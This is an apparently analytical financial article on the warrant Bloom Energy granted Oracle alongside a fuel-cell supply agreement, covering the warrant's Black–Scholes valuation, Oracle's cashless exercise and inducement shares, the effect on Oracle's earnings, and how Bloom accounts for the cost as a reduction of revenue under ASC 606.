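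After the announcement, Jefferies raised its rating on Bloom from sell to neutral and nearly doubled its price target to $187, according to *Jefferies upgrades Bloom Energy stock rating on Oracle order*, a summary of the bank's note. It had cut the target to $97 on March 27. The new target was still 15% below the April 14 close. Jefferies believed the order made Bloom's revenue into 2027 easier to predict, but warned that Bloom now had to deliver and that the stock could fall in the longer term. It expected Bloom to receive about $396 million from Oracle's warrant, but Bloom received none of it because Oracle chose a cashless exercise.

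The main practical doubt was about Bloom's manufacturing capacity. Bloom was still expanding its factories to two gigawatts a year, and Jefferies thought Oracle's order could use up much of its near-term output. The Miami Herald's article also listed uneven deliveries, low prices on very large projects and faster grid connections as risks. Faster grid connections would weaken Bloom's main selling point.

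Analysts' average target just after the announcement was $143.80, about a third below the stock price. TIKR's *Wall Street Is Behind on Bloom Energy Stock* counted nine buy ratings, twelve neutral ones and three sells, with targets from $55 to $207, and argued that analysts had not yet factored in the order. The argument has some merit, because such averages include old estimates, such as Bank of America's sell rating and $71 target from February 6. By July 31 the average had risen to $271.58, and Google Finance's three-month count showed no sell ratings. But analysts often raise their targets after a stock has gone up, so the later average does not prove that investors had priced the order correctly in April.

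### The price after April

Bloom's stock closed at $226.37 on April 28, according to MarketBeat, and jumped to $287.97 the next day on its quarterly results. It closed at $290.52 on May 1, the day Oracle exercised the warrant, according to Baselight's *Bloom Energy FY EPS consensus jumps 53% in 7 days* (2026). The price later reached a high of $351.28 but had fallen to $205.81 by July 31. It recovered to about $280 in early October, according to Google Finance, then fell to $202.46 on October 30, according to MarketBeat's *Bloom Energy (BE) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, and to $193.64 on November 13, according to EODHD. Moadel (2026), in *Bloom Energy Is Down 26% in a Month*, noted that the decline came even though Bloom had raised its forecast for the year three times. Some of the later moves had causes unrelated to the April agreement, including Hunterbrook's critical report and a force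 majeure notice, which claims that outside events excuse a failure to meet a contract. By December 3 the stock had rebounded strongly from its November lows and was up more than 120% for the year, according to Jadeja (2026), in *Bloom Energy Is Up Over 120% This Year. Can It Keep Running?*. That implies a price a little above $191, higher than the day before investors reacted to the Oracle agreement but lower than the day after.

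## What the warrant was worth and how Oracle cashed it in

The warrant was worth roughly $110 million when Bloom promised it to Oracle in October 2025. By the time Oracle exercised it on May 1, 2026, Bloom's stock had risen from $113.28 to $290.52, so the warrant was worth about $626 million.

### What the promise was worth in October

On October 28, the share price equaled the exercise price, so the warrant's whole value was time value. The usual way to estimate this is the Black–Scholes formula, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. For the right to buy one share of a company that pays no dividend, it is:

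value = S × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

S is the share price, K the exercise price, T the time to expiry in years, r the interest rate and σ the stock's annual volatility. Φ(d) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below d. The first half of the formula is today's value of the shares the holder may receive, counting only the outcomes in which exercising is profitable. The second half is today's value of what the holder would pay for them.

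Suppose the warrant lasts six months, volatility is 100% and interest is zero. S and K are both $113.28, so ln(S ÷ K) is zero too:

d₁ = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.7071 = 0.3536

d₂ = 0.3536 − 0.7071 = −0.3536

value = $113.28 × 0.63816 − $113.28 × 0.36184 = $31.30

For all 3,531,073 shares, that comes to $110.5 million. The second probability, 0.36184, is the chance within the model that the stock finishes above the exercise price. So Oracle would probably have let the warrant lapse, but the right to buy each share was still worth more than a quarter of the share price, because Oracle could gain a great deal without risking a loss.

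The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Value per share | Whole warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, 100% volatility, no interest | $31.30 | $110.5 million |
| Volatility of 60% | $19.03 | $67.2 million |
| Volatility of 80% | $25.23 | $89.1 million |
| Volatility of 120% | $37.23 | $131.5 million |
| Interest rate of 4% | $32.13 | $113.4 million |
| 346 days to expiry | $42.32 | $149.4 million |
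| Share price of $134.50 | $45.80 | $161.7 million |

Interest hardly matters over six months, but volatility matters a great deal. The formula uses the stock's future volatility, which nobody can observe. For a stock that had risen 385% in ten months, a volatility of 60% would have been a low guess.

The 346-day row includes the wait before Bloom issued the warrant, so it arguably better reflects what Oracle held, though nobody knew in October how long that wait would be.

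The last row uses the share price at 7:27 p.m. on October 28, after Bloom published its results. By then the promise was worth about $51 million more than at that day's market close.

Black and Scholes designed their formula for traded options on stocks that move smoothly, but Bloom's stock has risen by more than a fifth in a day at least three times since the agreement. Oracle also couldn't freely sell the warrant, and at first it had only a promise of one. These restrictions made the promise worth somewhat less to Oracle than the formula suggests.

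The value then fell with the stock. Bloom's shares ended 2025 at $86.89, and at that price a six-month warrant would have been worth about $58 million on the same assumptions. It had no intrinsic value, but a stock this volatile still had a fair chance of rising back above $113.28. According to Bloom Energy's *Revenue Recognition*, a note to its accounts, the warrant still had no grant date, so Bloom was measuring only an expected value.

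### Bloom's $251.6 million valuation

Bloom valued the warrant at $251.6 million when it issued it on April 9, which works out at $71.25 for each share Oracle could buy. Bloom's share price that day was $160.13, according to BamSEC's *Bloom Energy Corporation*, a page on trading by the company's insiders. The valuation therefore splits as follows:

intrinsic value = $160.13 − $113.28 = $46.85 a share, or $165.4 million

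time value = $71.25 − $46.85 = $24.40 a share, or $86.2 million

About a third of the valuation was for the chance that the stock would rise further in the next six months.

Willis gives Bloom's total but not the assumptions behind it. With 100% volatility and a zero interest rate, Black–Scholes gives $65.40 a share, or $231 million. Volatility of about 118% would give Bloom's figure of $71.25 a share. That is high but believable, since the stock's measured volatility later that month was 101%. Bloom could also have reached its figure with lower volatility and a share price nearer $167.

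A more important limitation is that investors did not know about the master services agreement on April 9. The companies had signed it in March, according to Bloom Energy's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), but did not announce it until April 13. When Bloom issued the warrant, both companies knew that Oracle intended to buy up to 2.8 gigawatts of fuel cells, but the share price did not yet reflect this.

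Valuing a warrant from the market price is normal and proper. By that method, $251.6 million was a reasonable estimate of what an outsider would have paid on April 9, but it was probably a low estimate of what the warrant was worth to a company that knew about the agreement. At the close on April 14, the first full day of trading after the announcement, the warrant's intrinsic value alone was $373 million.

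### The $316 million paper gain

The best-known figure for Oracle's profit dates from the hours after the announcement. GMT Eight's *Bloom Energy Market Cap Surpasses $50 Billion* (2026) put Oracle's unrealized gain at roughly $316 million, using an after-hours share price of nearly $203. A price of $202.77 reproduces it:

($202.77 − $113.28) × 3,531,073 = $316 million

This is the warrant's intrinsic value, which excludes its time value of about $41 million, assuming 100% volatility. Including time value, the warrant was worth around $357 million. At Reuters' after-hours price of $198.65, the gain is $301 million.

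Oracle profited from the news of its own order. The warrant's intrinsic value rose by about $150 million between the closes of April 13 and April 14. The gain was $126 million to $142 million if only the stock's abnormal return is counted.

### The exercise on May 1

Bloom's stock made its next big jump on April 29. The company had reported quarterly revenue of $751.1 million, against the $498.1 million that analysts expected, according to Rallies' *Bloom Energy Q1 Income $70.7M, $751.1M Revenue Beat Estimates*. Two days later, Oracle exercised the warrant. At that day's closing price of $290.52, its intrinsic value was:

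($290.52 − $113.28) × 3,531,073 = $625.8 million

Oracle chose a cashless exercise. The share price in the formula for this is a reference price, at which the two companies agree to value the shares Oracle gives up, and it need not be the day's closing price. Oracle received 1,905,433 shares under the formula, so it gave up the other 1,625,640. Those had to cover the total exercise price of $399,999,949:

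reference price = $399,999,949 ÷ 1,625,640 = $246.06

This reference price was $44.46 below the closing price, which was bad for Oracle. The lower the value placed on each share, the more shares Oracle had to give up. At $290.52, it would have given up only 1,376,842 shares. The difference is:

1,625,640 − 1,376,842 = 248,798

Bloom gave Oracle exactly that many inducement shares, 248,798. Together, the two batches came to 2,154,231 shares, the same number the formula produces at a reference price of $290.52. Changing that price by one cent would change the result by about 47 shares, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. Bloom's $72.3 million valuation of the inducement shares also matches the closing price, since 248,798 × $290.52 is $72.3 million.

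It seems almost certain, then, that Bloom calculated the inducement to bring Oracle up to what it would have received at the May 1 close. The most likely reason the reference price was lower is that the warrant averages the stock's price over several days, as many such contracts do. An average limits the effect of one unusual day, but it lags behind a stock that is rising fast. An average covering days before and after the jump from $226.37 to $287.97 could easily come to about $246.

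To three decimal places, the reference price is $246.057. This is some evidence that it is an average rather than a closing price, which would be a whole number of cents.

The averaging explanation is still an inference. The warrant's definition of the reference price would confirm or refute it. Any account of the inducement should be in Bloom's 10-Q for the quarter ended June 30, 2026.

Oracle could have paid $400 million in cash, received all 3,531,073 shares and been ahead by $626 million at the closing price. Under the cashless formula alone, it would have received shares worth $554 million. Bloom preferred to issue fewer shares, but Oracle had no reason to accept $72 million less, so Bloom made up the difference with the extra "inducement" shares.

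Even so, the two companies negotiated this payment while sharing a director, Michael Boskin, as Bloom Energy disclosed in the prospectus supplement. That is a reason to check the terms closely, but on these numbers Oracle did no better than if it had paid cash.

### What each method cost Bloom

Bloom Energy had 284,439,096 shares outstanding on April 20. With that count and the May 1 closing price, the methods compare as follows:

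| | Cash exercise | Cashless, formula only | Cashless, with inducement shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | 3,531,073 | 1,905,433 | 2,154,231 |
| Cash paid to Bloom | $400 million | None | None |
| Value of the new shares | $1,026 million | $554 million | $626 million |
| Oracle's gain | $626 million | $554 million | $626 million |
| Oracle's stake afterward | 1.23% | 0.67% | 0.75% |

The cashless exercise diluted the ownership of Bloom's other shareholders less than a cash exercise would have. An investor who owned 10% of Bloom before the exercise owned 9.92% afterward, compared with 9.88% if Oracle had paid cash.

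This comparison makes the cashless method look better than it was. After a cash exercise, the investor would have owned a slightly smaller share of a company with $400 million more in cash. Either way, the other shareholders gave up $626 million of value, about $2.20 for each share they held. Bloom was in effect choosing whether to sell 1,376,842 more shares at $290.52 each, for a total of $400 million.

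Bloom evidently didn't want to. Bloom Energy (2026) reported that it raised only $7.3 million from issuing stock in the second quarter, which confirms that Oracle did not pay it $400 million. It ended June with almost $2.7 billion in cash. On June 1, Sridhar told Bloomberg that Bloom could recover the cost of a new factory through sales in six months and didn't need to raise capital.

Bloom might have done better with the cash, though it could not have known on May 1 which way its share price would go. On July 28, its shares traded at $168.85, according to Associated Press' *Bloom Energy* (2026). At that price, Bloom could have bought back the additional 1,376,842 shares for about $232 million and kept the remaining $168 million. But the stock had traded as high as $351.28, and at that price the same purchase would have cost $484 million.

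Bloom's share count grew by 8.9 million between April 20 and June 30, and Oracle's shares made up about a quarter of that increase.

### Why Oracle did not wait

Oracle exercised the warrant 161 days before it expired, which meant giving up the remaining time value. By then there was little left to give up. The table applies Black–Scholes to all four dates, with 100% volatility and no interest:

| Date | Share price | Intrinsic value | Time value |
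|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | $113.28 | None | $110.5 million |
| April 9, 2026 | $160.13 | $165.4 million | $65.5 million |
| April 13, 2026, after hours | $202.77 | $316.0 million | $41.1 million |
| May 1, 2026 | $290.52 | $625.8 million | $14.4 million |

Oracle would have wanted to let the warrant lapse only if the stock fell 61% from its May 1 level. The right to let it lapse was therefore worth little, about $28 million even at 120% volatility.

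However, Oracle's large gain depended on one very volatile stock. A fall of 6.4%, roughly a typical daily move for Bloom in April, would have reduced the warrant's intrinsic value by about $66 million. Exercising the warrant gave Oracle shares it could sell, though it did not by itself remove this risk.

If Oracle had still held the warrant on July 28, when the stock was at $168.85, its intrinsic value would have been $196 million, or $430 million less than on May 1. In early October, shortly before the deadline, the stock was back at about $280, which would have put the value near $589 million. Oracle therefore avoided the summer drop, but waiting until the deadline might have cost it only a little.

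### The sale and Oracle's earnings

The prospectus supplement of April 27 named Oracle as the seller and registered all 3,531,073 shares that Oracle could buy by exercising the full warrant for cash. Bloom Energy agreed to pay the registration costs and to keep the registration in force until October 9 or until Oracle had sold every share, whichever came later. Bloom would receive none of the proceeds from Oracle's sales.

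The document allowed Oracle to sell through ordinary trades on the exchange, sell a large block to a broker, or hedge with borrowed shares. By hedging, Oracle may have fixed the price of some shares before it exercised the warrant. Selling on the exchange would not have been difficult, because Oracle received 2,154,231 shares, about a fifth of the average daily trading volume in April.

On June 10, Oracle listed "selling" its Bloom warrants among the one-time events of its fiscal year 2026, which ended on May 31. It presumably meant that it had sold the shares from the exercise within the month. Oracle did not give a price, and each $10 difference in the average sale price would change its proceeds by about $21.5 million.

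Willis later asked Oracle how much it had made and whether it had sold the shares. Oracle had not replied by publication, and Willis reported that neither company had disclosed the amount.

Oracle reported adjusted ("non-GAAP") earnings of $2.11 a share for the quarter from March to May. This figure leaves out certain costs, such as employees' stock awards, but includes one-time investment gains. Oracle said the figure would have been $2.03 without those gains.

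The gains therefore added eight cents a share. Oracle's adjusted profit was $6.2 billion, which at $2.11 a share implies about 2.94 billion shares:

$0.08 × 2.94 billion = $235 million

Because Oracle rounds its earnings to the nearest cent, the actual after-tax amount could be from about $205 million to $265 million. That is much less than the warrant's value on May 1. If Oracle had recorded the whole $626 million as profit that quarter and paid tax at 20%, earnings would have risen by about 17 cents a share.

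One possible explanation is that Oracle treated part of the warrant as a discount on the fuel cells it buys from Bloom. American accounting rules generally require a customer to count anything of value it receives from a supplier as a reduction in the price of what it buys. Bloom valued the warrant at issue and the inducement shares at $323.9 million in total. Subtracting that from $626 million leaves $302 million, or about $242 million after 20% tax, which is eight cents a share.

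The match is only suggestive. It assumes a tax rate and a sale price close to $290.52, and Oracle's figure is net and may include other investments. If the explanation is right, the remaining $323.9 million will add to Oracle's profits more slowly, by lowering the cost of its power equipment. Oracle's 10-K, its annual report to the regulator, would be the place to check.

The one-time gains added much more to the full year, raising adjusted earnings from $6.83 to $7.63 a share and growth from 13% to 27%. But 72 of those 80 cents came in the first three quarters, before Bloom had issued the warrant. Most of the 72 cents probably came from the sale of Ampere, Oracle's chip business, which Oracle listed alongside the warrants.

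Oracle included the gains in its headline growth for fiscal 2026, but in the same announcement it excluded them from that year's earnings when calculating expected growth for fiscal 2027. On that basis, its forecast of $8.05 a share was an 18% increase. Compared with the headline figure of $7.63 for fiscal 2026, the increase is less than 6%.

The money made little difference to Oracle's finances. Oracle's negative cash flow for the year averaged about $65 million a day, so even $626 million would have covered less than ten days.

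### Why the published figures differ

At least six dollar figures describe this one warrant:

| Figure | What it measures | Date of the share price |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million | Black–Scholes estimate of the promised warrant | October 28, 2025 |
| $251.6 million | Bloom's valuation of the warrant at issue | April 9, 2026 |
| $316 million | Intrinsic value after the announcement | April 13, 2026 |
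| $323.9 million | Bloom's valuation of the warrant at issue plus the inducement shares | April 9 and May 1, 2026 |
| $400 million | Total exercise price, which Oracle never paid in cash | October 28, 2025 |
| $626 million | Market value of all the shares Oracle received | May 1, 2026 |

The $316 million and the $323.9 million measure different things and are close only by coincidence. The first is what Oracle would have gained by exercising at an after-hours price on April 13. The second adds together two values that Bloom measured 22 days apart, and Willis cautioned that it was not Oracle's profit.

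The $626 million is larger because it includes the rise in Bloom's stock while Oracle held the warrant:

$251.6 million + $302.0 million + $72.3 million = $625.9 million

The middle figure is the increase in value between April 9 and May 1, excluding the inducement shares. Bloom's $323.9 million doesn't include this increase because it uses the warrant's value on the day of issue. Bloom's shareholders still bore this cost, because the shares were worth that much more by the time Bloom issued them to Oracle.

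## How the warrant's cost passes through Bloom's accounts

Bloom recorded a cost of $323.9 million for Oracle's warrant and the inducement shares, but it had charged only about $18 million of that against revenue by June 30, 2026. It kept the rest on its balance sheet as a customer consideration asset, which it will charge against revenue as it delivers fuel cells.

### Why shares given to a customer reduce revenue

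Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue, a company that gives a customer cash, shares or warrants must normally subtract their value from its revenue, much as if it had cut its prices. Without this rule, a supplier could sell a machine for $100, hand back $10 of stock and still report $100 of revenue.

An exception applies when the stock pays for something distinct that the supplier could have bought separately, such as advertising. If the customer ran an advertising campaign worth $4 in return for the $10 of stock, the supplier would record $4 as an advertising expense and subtract only the other $6 from revenue. Bloom is subtracting the warrant's whole cost from revenue, so it evidently did not think it was buying any such service from Oracle.

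The supplier subtracts the cost as it delivers the goods, even if it hands over the stock earlier. Suppose a customer receives $10 of stock up front and then buys five machines at $20 each:

| Event | Cash received | Revenue | Asset remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier issues the stock | None | None | $10 |
| Delivers the first machine | $20 | $18 | $8 |
| Delivers the second machine | $20 | $18 | $6 |
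| Delivers the other three | $60 | $54 | None |

The supplier records $90 in revenue, although the customer paid $100 in cash. The asset is in effect a prepaid discount. Nobody owes the supplier that money, and the supplier could not sell the asset.

Under a second standard, ASC 718, a company values the stock on the grant date, when both sides have agreed on the main terms, and does not change the cost if the share price later moves. Bloom had no grant date until it issued the warrant on April 9, so before then it had to estimate the value at the end of each quarter and correct its earlier charges.

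The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets these rules, clarified them in a 2025 update, ASU 2025-04, mainly for stock that customers earn by buying more. Under the update, a target for purchases by the customer or by the customer's own customers is a performance condition, so the supplier must estimate whether the target will be met. The update also clarifies that the separate limit in ASC 606 on counting uncertain revenue does not apply to these awards.

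The accounting update has little effect on the size of the Oracle warrant's cost, because the warrant vested immediately and had no purchase target. Companies can wait to apply the update until fiscal years starting after December 15, 2026, but Bloom Energy already cited it in its 2025 accounts.

### Why Oracle is the "customer's customer"

The revenue rule also covers payments a company makes to its customers' customers. For example, a cereal maker that sells to supermarkets but gives coupons to shoppers subtracts the cost of the coupons from its own revenue. Bloom had made such payments before it dealt with Oracle, and it listed one of $9.6 million in 2024.

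Oracle signed its master services agreement directly with Bloom, but Bloom's accounts place another buyer between them. Bloom's management explained the arrangement on a July 28 earnings call, according to the call notes in Dolphin Research's *BE (Trans)* (2026). Every deal starts with a contract between Bloom and the company that will use the power. That company can buy the fuel cells outright, but most prefer to pay over time. For those that do, Bloom finds a financier to buy the equipment and supply it to the user under the original contract. "Customer" in Bloom's disclosures can therefore mean either the financier or the user.

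One of these financiers is Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company. It set aside $5 billion for Bloom projects in autumn 2025 and raised the total to $25 billion in June 2026. Bloom and Brookfield jointly own ventures that buy the fuel cells. If one of these ventures supplies Oracle, the chain works like this:

| From | To | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Joint venture | Fuel cells |
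| Joint venture | Bloom | The purchase price, which Bloom records as revenue |
| Joint venture | Oracle | Electricity, or the use of the equipment |
| Oracle | Joint venture | Payments over time |
| Bloom | Oracle | The warrant, whose cost Bloom subtracts from revenue |

In its second-quarter results, Bloom Energy (2026) labeled the warrant's cost a related-party item. That would fit a sale through the Brookfield joint ventures, which Bloom partly owns. But Bloom and Oracle also share a director, which could explain the label too, so it does not prove that a Brookfield venture buys Oracle's fuel cells.

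The joint ventures were very important to Bloom's revenue for two quarters. Hunterbrook's *Bloom's Big Lie*, the short seller's critical report, calculated their share for the last quarter of 2025. For 2026, Bloom's results give revenue from all related parties:

| Quarter | Total revenue | From related parties | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $401.2 million | $27.1 million | 6.8% | Bloom Energy |
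| October–December 2025 | $778 million | $574 million, joint ventures only | 74% | Hunterbrook |
| January–March 2026 | $751.1 million | $373.3 million | 49.7% | Bloom Energy |
| April–June 2026 | $1,065.4 million | $2.8 million | 0.3% | Bloom Energy |

Related-party revenue may not all come from Brookfield's ventures. The $27.1 million in the first row predates the Brookfield arrangement, so it must have come from another related party.

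Dolphin Research's notes describe a deal in which another financier, Industrial Development Funding, bought equipment for a data center customer and contributed meaningfully to second-quarter revenue. Bloom's management called the financier an independent third party, so its purchases would not count as related-party revenue. The fall to $2.8 million therefore does not mean that Bloom stopped relying on financiers. Management also said that one or two customers can dominate any quarter, depending on when large sites are ready for delivery.

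Bloom invested only $22.8 million in the Brookfield ventures in the first half of 2026, when related-party revenue came to $376.1 million. Because Bloom owns part of each venture, it must defer some of the profit on its sales to them and recognize that profit over the life of the equipment. The warrant is a separate cost that reduces revenue regardless of who finances the purchase.

### From the promise to a $306.5 million asset

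Bloom began recording the warrant's cost more than three months before it issued the warrant. On December 31, 2025, with its stock far below the exercise price, it estimated that the promised warrant was worth $55.9 million. Bloom had already completed part of the work in Oracle's signed orders, so it deducted the same proportion of the warrant's value from revenue. The deduction was $15.9 million, implying that about 28% of the work was complete.

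In the first quarter of 2026, Bloom recorded –$3.1 million, adding that amount back to revenue, even though the warrant had become much more valuable by then. At the April 1 share price of $132.45, Black–Scholes gives a value of about $157 million, assuming 100% volatility and a zero interest rate. If Bloom had still completed 28.5% of Oracle's orders, its total charge should have risen to about $45 million.

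Instead, the total fell to $12.9 million, or about 8% of $157 million. The master services agreement the companies signed in March probably explains the drop. Once Oracle had ordered much more, the fuel cells Bloom had already delivered made up a smaller share of all those ordered. For that share to fall from 28.5% to about 8%, the orders must have grown to roughly three and a half times their earlier size, or more if Bloom also delivered fuel cells to Oracle that quarter.

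Bloom charged another $5.0 million in the second quarter, but some or all of this may relate to earlier deliveries. Once Bloom fixed the warrant's value at $251.6 million, it had to correct its charges for fuel cells it had already delivered. Eight percent of $251.6 million is about $20 million, slightly more than the $17.9 million Bloom had charged in total by June 30. So the $5.0 million is not evidence that many new fuel cells reached Oracle that quarter.

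The charges and the two recorded values come close to explaining the asset:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Warrant, valued on April 9 | $251.60 million |
| Inducement shares, valued on May 1 | + $72.30 million |
| Charged in the last quarter of 2025 | − $15.95 million |
| Added back in the first quarter of 2026 | + $3.09 million |
| Charged in the second quarter of 2026 | − $5.01 million |
| **Expected asset on June 30** | **$306.03 million** |
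| **Asset on Bloom's balance sheet** | **$306.50 million** |

Rounding in the first two figures explains at most $0.1 million of the remaining $0.47 million difference. The rest is unexplained, but it is less than 0.2% of the asset.

The close match also indicates that Bloom added the $72.3 million cost of the inducement shares to the asset and will spread it over future deliveries, as it does with the warrant. If Bloom had charged the whole cost immediately, the asset would have been only about $234 million.

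Bloom's decision to treat the warrant and the extra shares as one discount is debatable. Bloom gave Oracle the extra shares for choosing a cashless exercise, which has no obvious connection to fuel cell deliveries. However, Oracle received them only because it held a warrant tied to the power partnership, and they probably just made up for a low reference price. The treatment is reasonable, but it kept a $72.3 million cost out of the second quarter, when Bloom reported a pre-tax profit of $200.3 million.

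Bloom recorded the other side of these entries as paid-in capital, the part of shareholders' equity that normally comes from selling shares. The warrant and inducement shares added about $308 million to paid-in capital in the first half of 2026, more than half of that account's total increase. This made Bloom's balance sheet look stronger without bringing in any cash.

### How quickly Bloom will charge the rest

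Bloom split the asset into a current part of $91.0 million, which it expected to charge by June 30, 2027, and a long-term part of $215.5 million, which it expected to charge after that date. The long-term part was about 70% of the remaining cost.

This pace is surprisingly slow if the cost covers only the 1.2 gigawatts of contracted capacity. The $323.9 million would then come to $270 per kilowatt, so the charges up to June 2027 would cover about 400 megawatts, and Bloom would have to deliver the other 800 megawatts after that. But in April the companies said installation was already under way and would continue into 2027.

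Spreading the cost over the full 2.8 gigawatts fits that schedule better. At $116 per kilowatt, the same charges would cover about 940 megawatts by June 2027, leaving only 260 megawatts of the contracted capacity. A company can sometimes spread an upfront payment over purchases it reasonably expects, as well as those under contract. If Bloom does this, its charge on each delivery will depend partly on orders that Oracle has not placed.

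However, in its 2025 accounts Bloom spread the cost only over signed orders. Delays could also explain the slow schedule, and Project Jupiter still lacked an air quality permit in October. Readers can find out which method Bloom now uses in the accounting policy note in its 10-Q.

If Bloom charged the current part of the asset evenly, it would subtract about $22.7 million from revenue each quarter, and the asset would have fallen to about $284 million by September 30. This is an estimate, since deliveries rarely follow an even schedule. The actual balance should appear in Bloom's third-quarter 10-Q.

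Even at that pace, a charge of $22.7 million would equal only about 1.8% of Bloom's third-quarter revenue, which was $1.24 billion according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026). It would take a larger share of profit, because it lowers revenue without lowering the cost of making the fuel cells. At a gross margin of 34%, the charge would reduce the margin by about 1.2 percentage points.

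The charge lowers net income but does not reduce Bloom's cash, so Bloom adds it back when calculating cash flow from operations. The warrant therefore cannot have caused the cash outflow from Bloom's operations in the third quarter. Those operations used $27 million that quarter despite Bloom's profit, and its chief financial officer blamed the delay between large deliveries and payment, according to Dong Jing (董静).

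### Bloom's adjusted figures include the cost

Bloom leaves employees' stock awards out of its adjusted figures, so an investor might expect it to leave out Oracle's warrant too.

Bloom apparently does not exclude the warrant charge from its adjusted results. In the second-quarter results, adjusted and official revenue are both $1,065.4 million, so Bloom did not add the charge back to revenue. The tables that explain its adjusted profit have no separate line for the warrant.

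Bloom probably did not include the charge under employees' stock awards. The warrant entry rose by $8.1 million between the first and second quarters of 2026, from –$3.1 million to $5.0 million, but the adjustment for stock awards in the gross profit on products rose by only $0.2 million. That adjustment should have changed far more if it had included the warrant.

Bloom deserves credit for this, because the discount is a real cost of winning sales. In the second quarter, the $5.0 million charge reduced the official gross margin by only about 0.3 percentage points. As deliveries to Oracle increase, larger charges will reduce both the official and the adjusted margins, even if manufacturing costs don't change.

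### The warrant as a discount per kilowatt

Without a published price, the size of the discount depends on an estimate. Jefferies' figure of $3.2 million per megawatt equals $3,200 per kilowatt.

Bloom's production plans provide a rough check on the Jefferies figure. In October 2025, management said that factory capacity of two gigawatts a year would support about four times Bloom's 2025 revenue (Kindig, 2025, *Bloom Energy Q3 Doubling Capacity in FY2026 for 4x 2025 Revenue*). Bloom's revenue from products and installation in 2025 was $1,735 million. Four times that, divided by two million kilowatts, is about $3,470 per kilowatt, which is close to the Jefferies figure. Management may have meant total revenue, including service and electricity, which would give about $4,050.

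With a price of $3,200, the discount is:

| Measure of the warrant's cost | Over 1.2 gigawatts | Over 2.8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| $110.5 million, estimated value when promised | $92 per kilowatt, or 2.9% | $39 per kilowatt, or 1.2% |
| $323.9 million, recorded by Bloom | $270 per kilowatt, or 8.4% | $116 per kilowatt, or 3.6% |
| $626 million, value of the shares Oracle received | $522 per kilowatt, or 16.3% | $224 per kilowatt, or 7.0% |

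At $4,050 per kilowatt, the recorded cost would be a discount of 6.7% on the contracted capacity and 2.9% on the full amount.

The recorded cost best measures how the warrant will affect Bloom's reported revenue, while the $626 million better reflects the cost to Bloom's other shareholders. The $302 million difference will never appear as a cost in Bloom's accounts.

The first row is closest to what Bloom might have thought it was offering in October. Bloom offered a warrant whose cost would rise with its own share price, and the price then rose steeply, so Bloom probably did not intend to give Oracle a 16% discount.

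An 8.4% discount is significant for a manufacturer. At a 34% gross margin, Bloom would keep about $1,090 of each $3,200 after direct costs, and the $270 discount is a quarter of that. If Oracle bought the full 2.8 gigawatts, the warrant would equal only about a tenth of the gross profit, because Oracle would receive no more shares for the additional orders.

The discount is also an average. Unlike a normal volume discount, the warrant does not give Oracle a further discount for buying one more kilowatt.

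### What happens if deliveries stop

A delay alone would not remove the asset. If Oracle postponed a site by a year but still planned to take the fuel cells, Bloom would charge the cost later and might move part of the asset from current to long-term. Bloom's reported margins would be slightly higher during the delay because it would record less of the discount.

Bloom can keep the warrant's remaining cost on its balance sheet as an asset only while it expects enough revenue from Oracle's projects to recover it. If Oracle cancelled all its orders, Bloom would have to write off whatever remained, normally by reducing revenue. On June 30, the write-off would have been $306.5 million, enough to turn the second quarter's pre-tax profit of $200.3 million into a loss of about $106 million and reduce shareholders' equity by almost a fifth.

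Bloom would lose no cash from the write-off itself, but it hasn't disclosed any right to get the shares back. Losing Oracle's future orders would probably hurt Bloom far more than the accounting charge.

If Bloom spreads the warrant's cost over the full 2.8 gigawatts and Oracle declined to order the remaining 1.6 gigawatts, Bloom would have to spread the rest of the cost over fewer fuel cells, which would increase the charge on each one. The charge would not change if Bloom spreads the cost over only the contracted capacity.

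The contracts with financiers offer some protection. On the July call, Bloom's management said that customers can move equipment to other projects if one is late, and that financiers must still take delivery, according to Dolphin Research. If Oracle moved fuel cells between its own sites, Bloom could keep charging the warrant's cost as planned. If a different company took them, Bloom would still make the sale but might have to write down the asset it recorded for the warrant, because it gave Oracle the shares to win Oracle's business.

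Bloom's published order figures don't clearly show how safe the asset is. According to Webull, critics have compared the company's $20 billion "contracted backlog" with the roughly $492 million of remaining performance obligations (work contracted but not yet done) in its regulatory filings. At $3,200 per kilowatt, Oracle's contracted capacity alone would be worth $3.84 billion, so most of it cannot be in the $492 million.

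The figure may be low because Bloom Energy leaves out contracts that it originally expected to last a year or less. Bloom may also count an Oracle project only once the financier, its direct customer, has ordered the equipment. The low figure means that the asset depends largely on deliveries that Bloom has not included in its reported performance obligations, but not necessarily that Oracle's orders are weak.

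## Whether the warrant binds Oracle and Bloom together

The warrant did very little to tie Oracle to Bloom, because Oracle could collect its whole gain without buying another fuel cell. Oracle exercised the warrant after 22 days and reported the sale within the same fiscal year. The warrant makes more sense as a reward for orders Oracle had already agreed to place. The power contracts and the difficulty of redesigning a data center's power supply probably tie the companies together much more strongly.

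### Why a stake might keep a customer loyal

A customer that owns part of its supplier gets back some of the profit on everything it buys. Suppose the customer owns 20% of a supplier that makes $30 of profit on each $100 machine. The customer's share of that profit is $6, so a rival would have to charge less than $94 to offer a better deal. The supplier may therefore feel safer building a factory to serve that customer.

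A stake can also make a company's promise believable if the company would lose the stake by breaking the promise. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) compares such arrangements to hostages. Oracle's warrant doesn't work this way, because Oracle would have lost no shares by cancelling an order.

The profit-sharing argument is weak here too, because Oracle's stake was small. Bloom would keep about $1,090 of each kilowatt's estimated $3,200 price. Oracle owned about 0.75% of Bloom after the exercise, so its share would have been about $8, or a quarter of 1% of the price. Oracle would still have saved money by buying from a rival that undercut Bloom by 1%.

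But a large order can raise a supplier's stock by much more than the profit on that order, because investors expect more orders to follow. Suppose Oracle had kept its 2,154,231 shares and was choosing a supplier for the 1.6 gigawatts it had not yet ordered, which would cost about $5.1 billion. A rival that charged 1% less would save Oracle $51 million. Choosing Bloom would make up for the lost savings only if the news raised Bloom's stock by more than 8% from its May 1 price.

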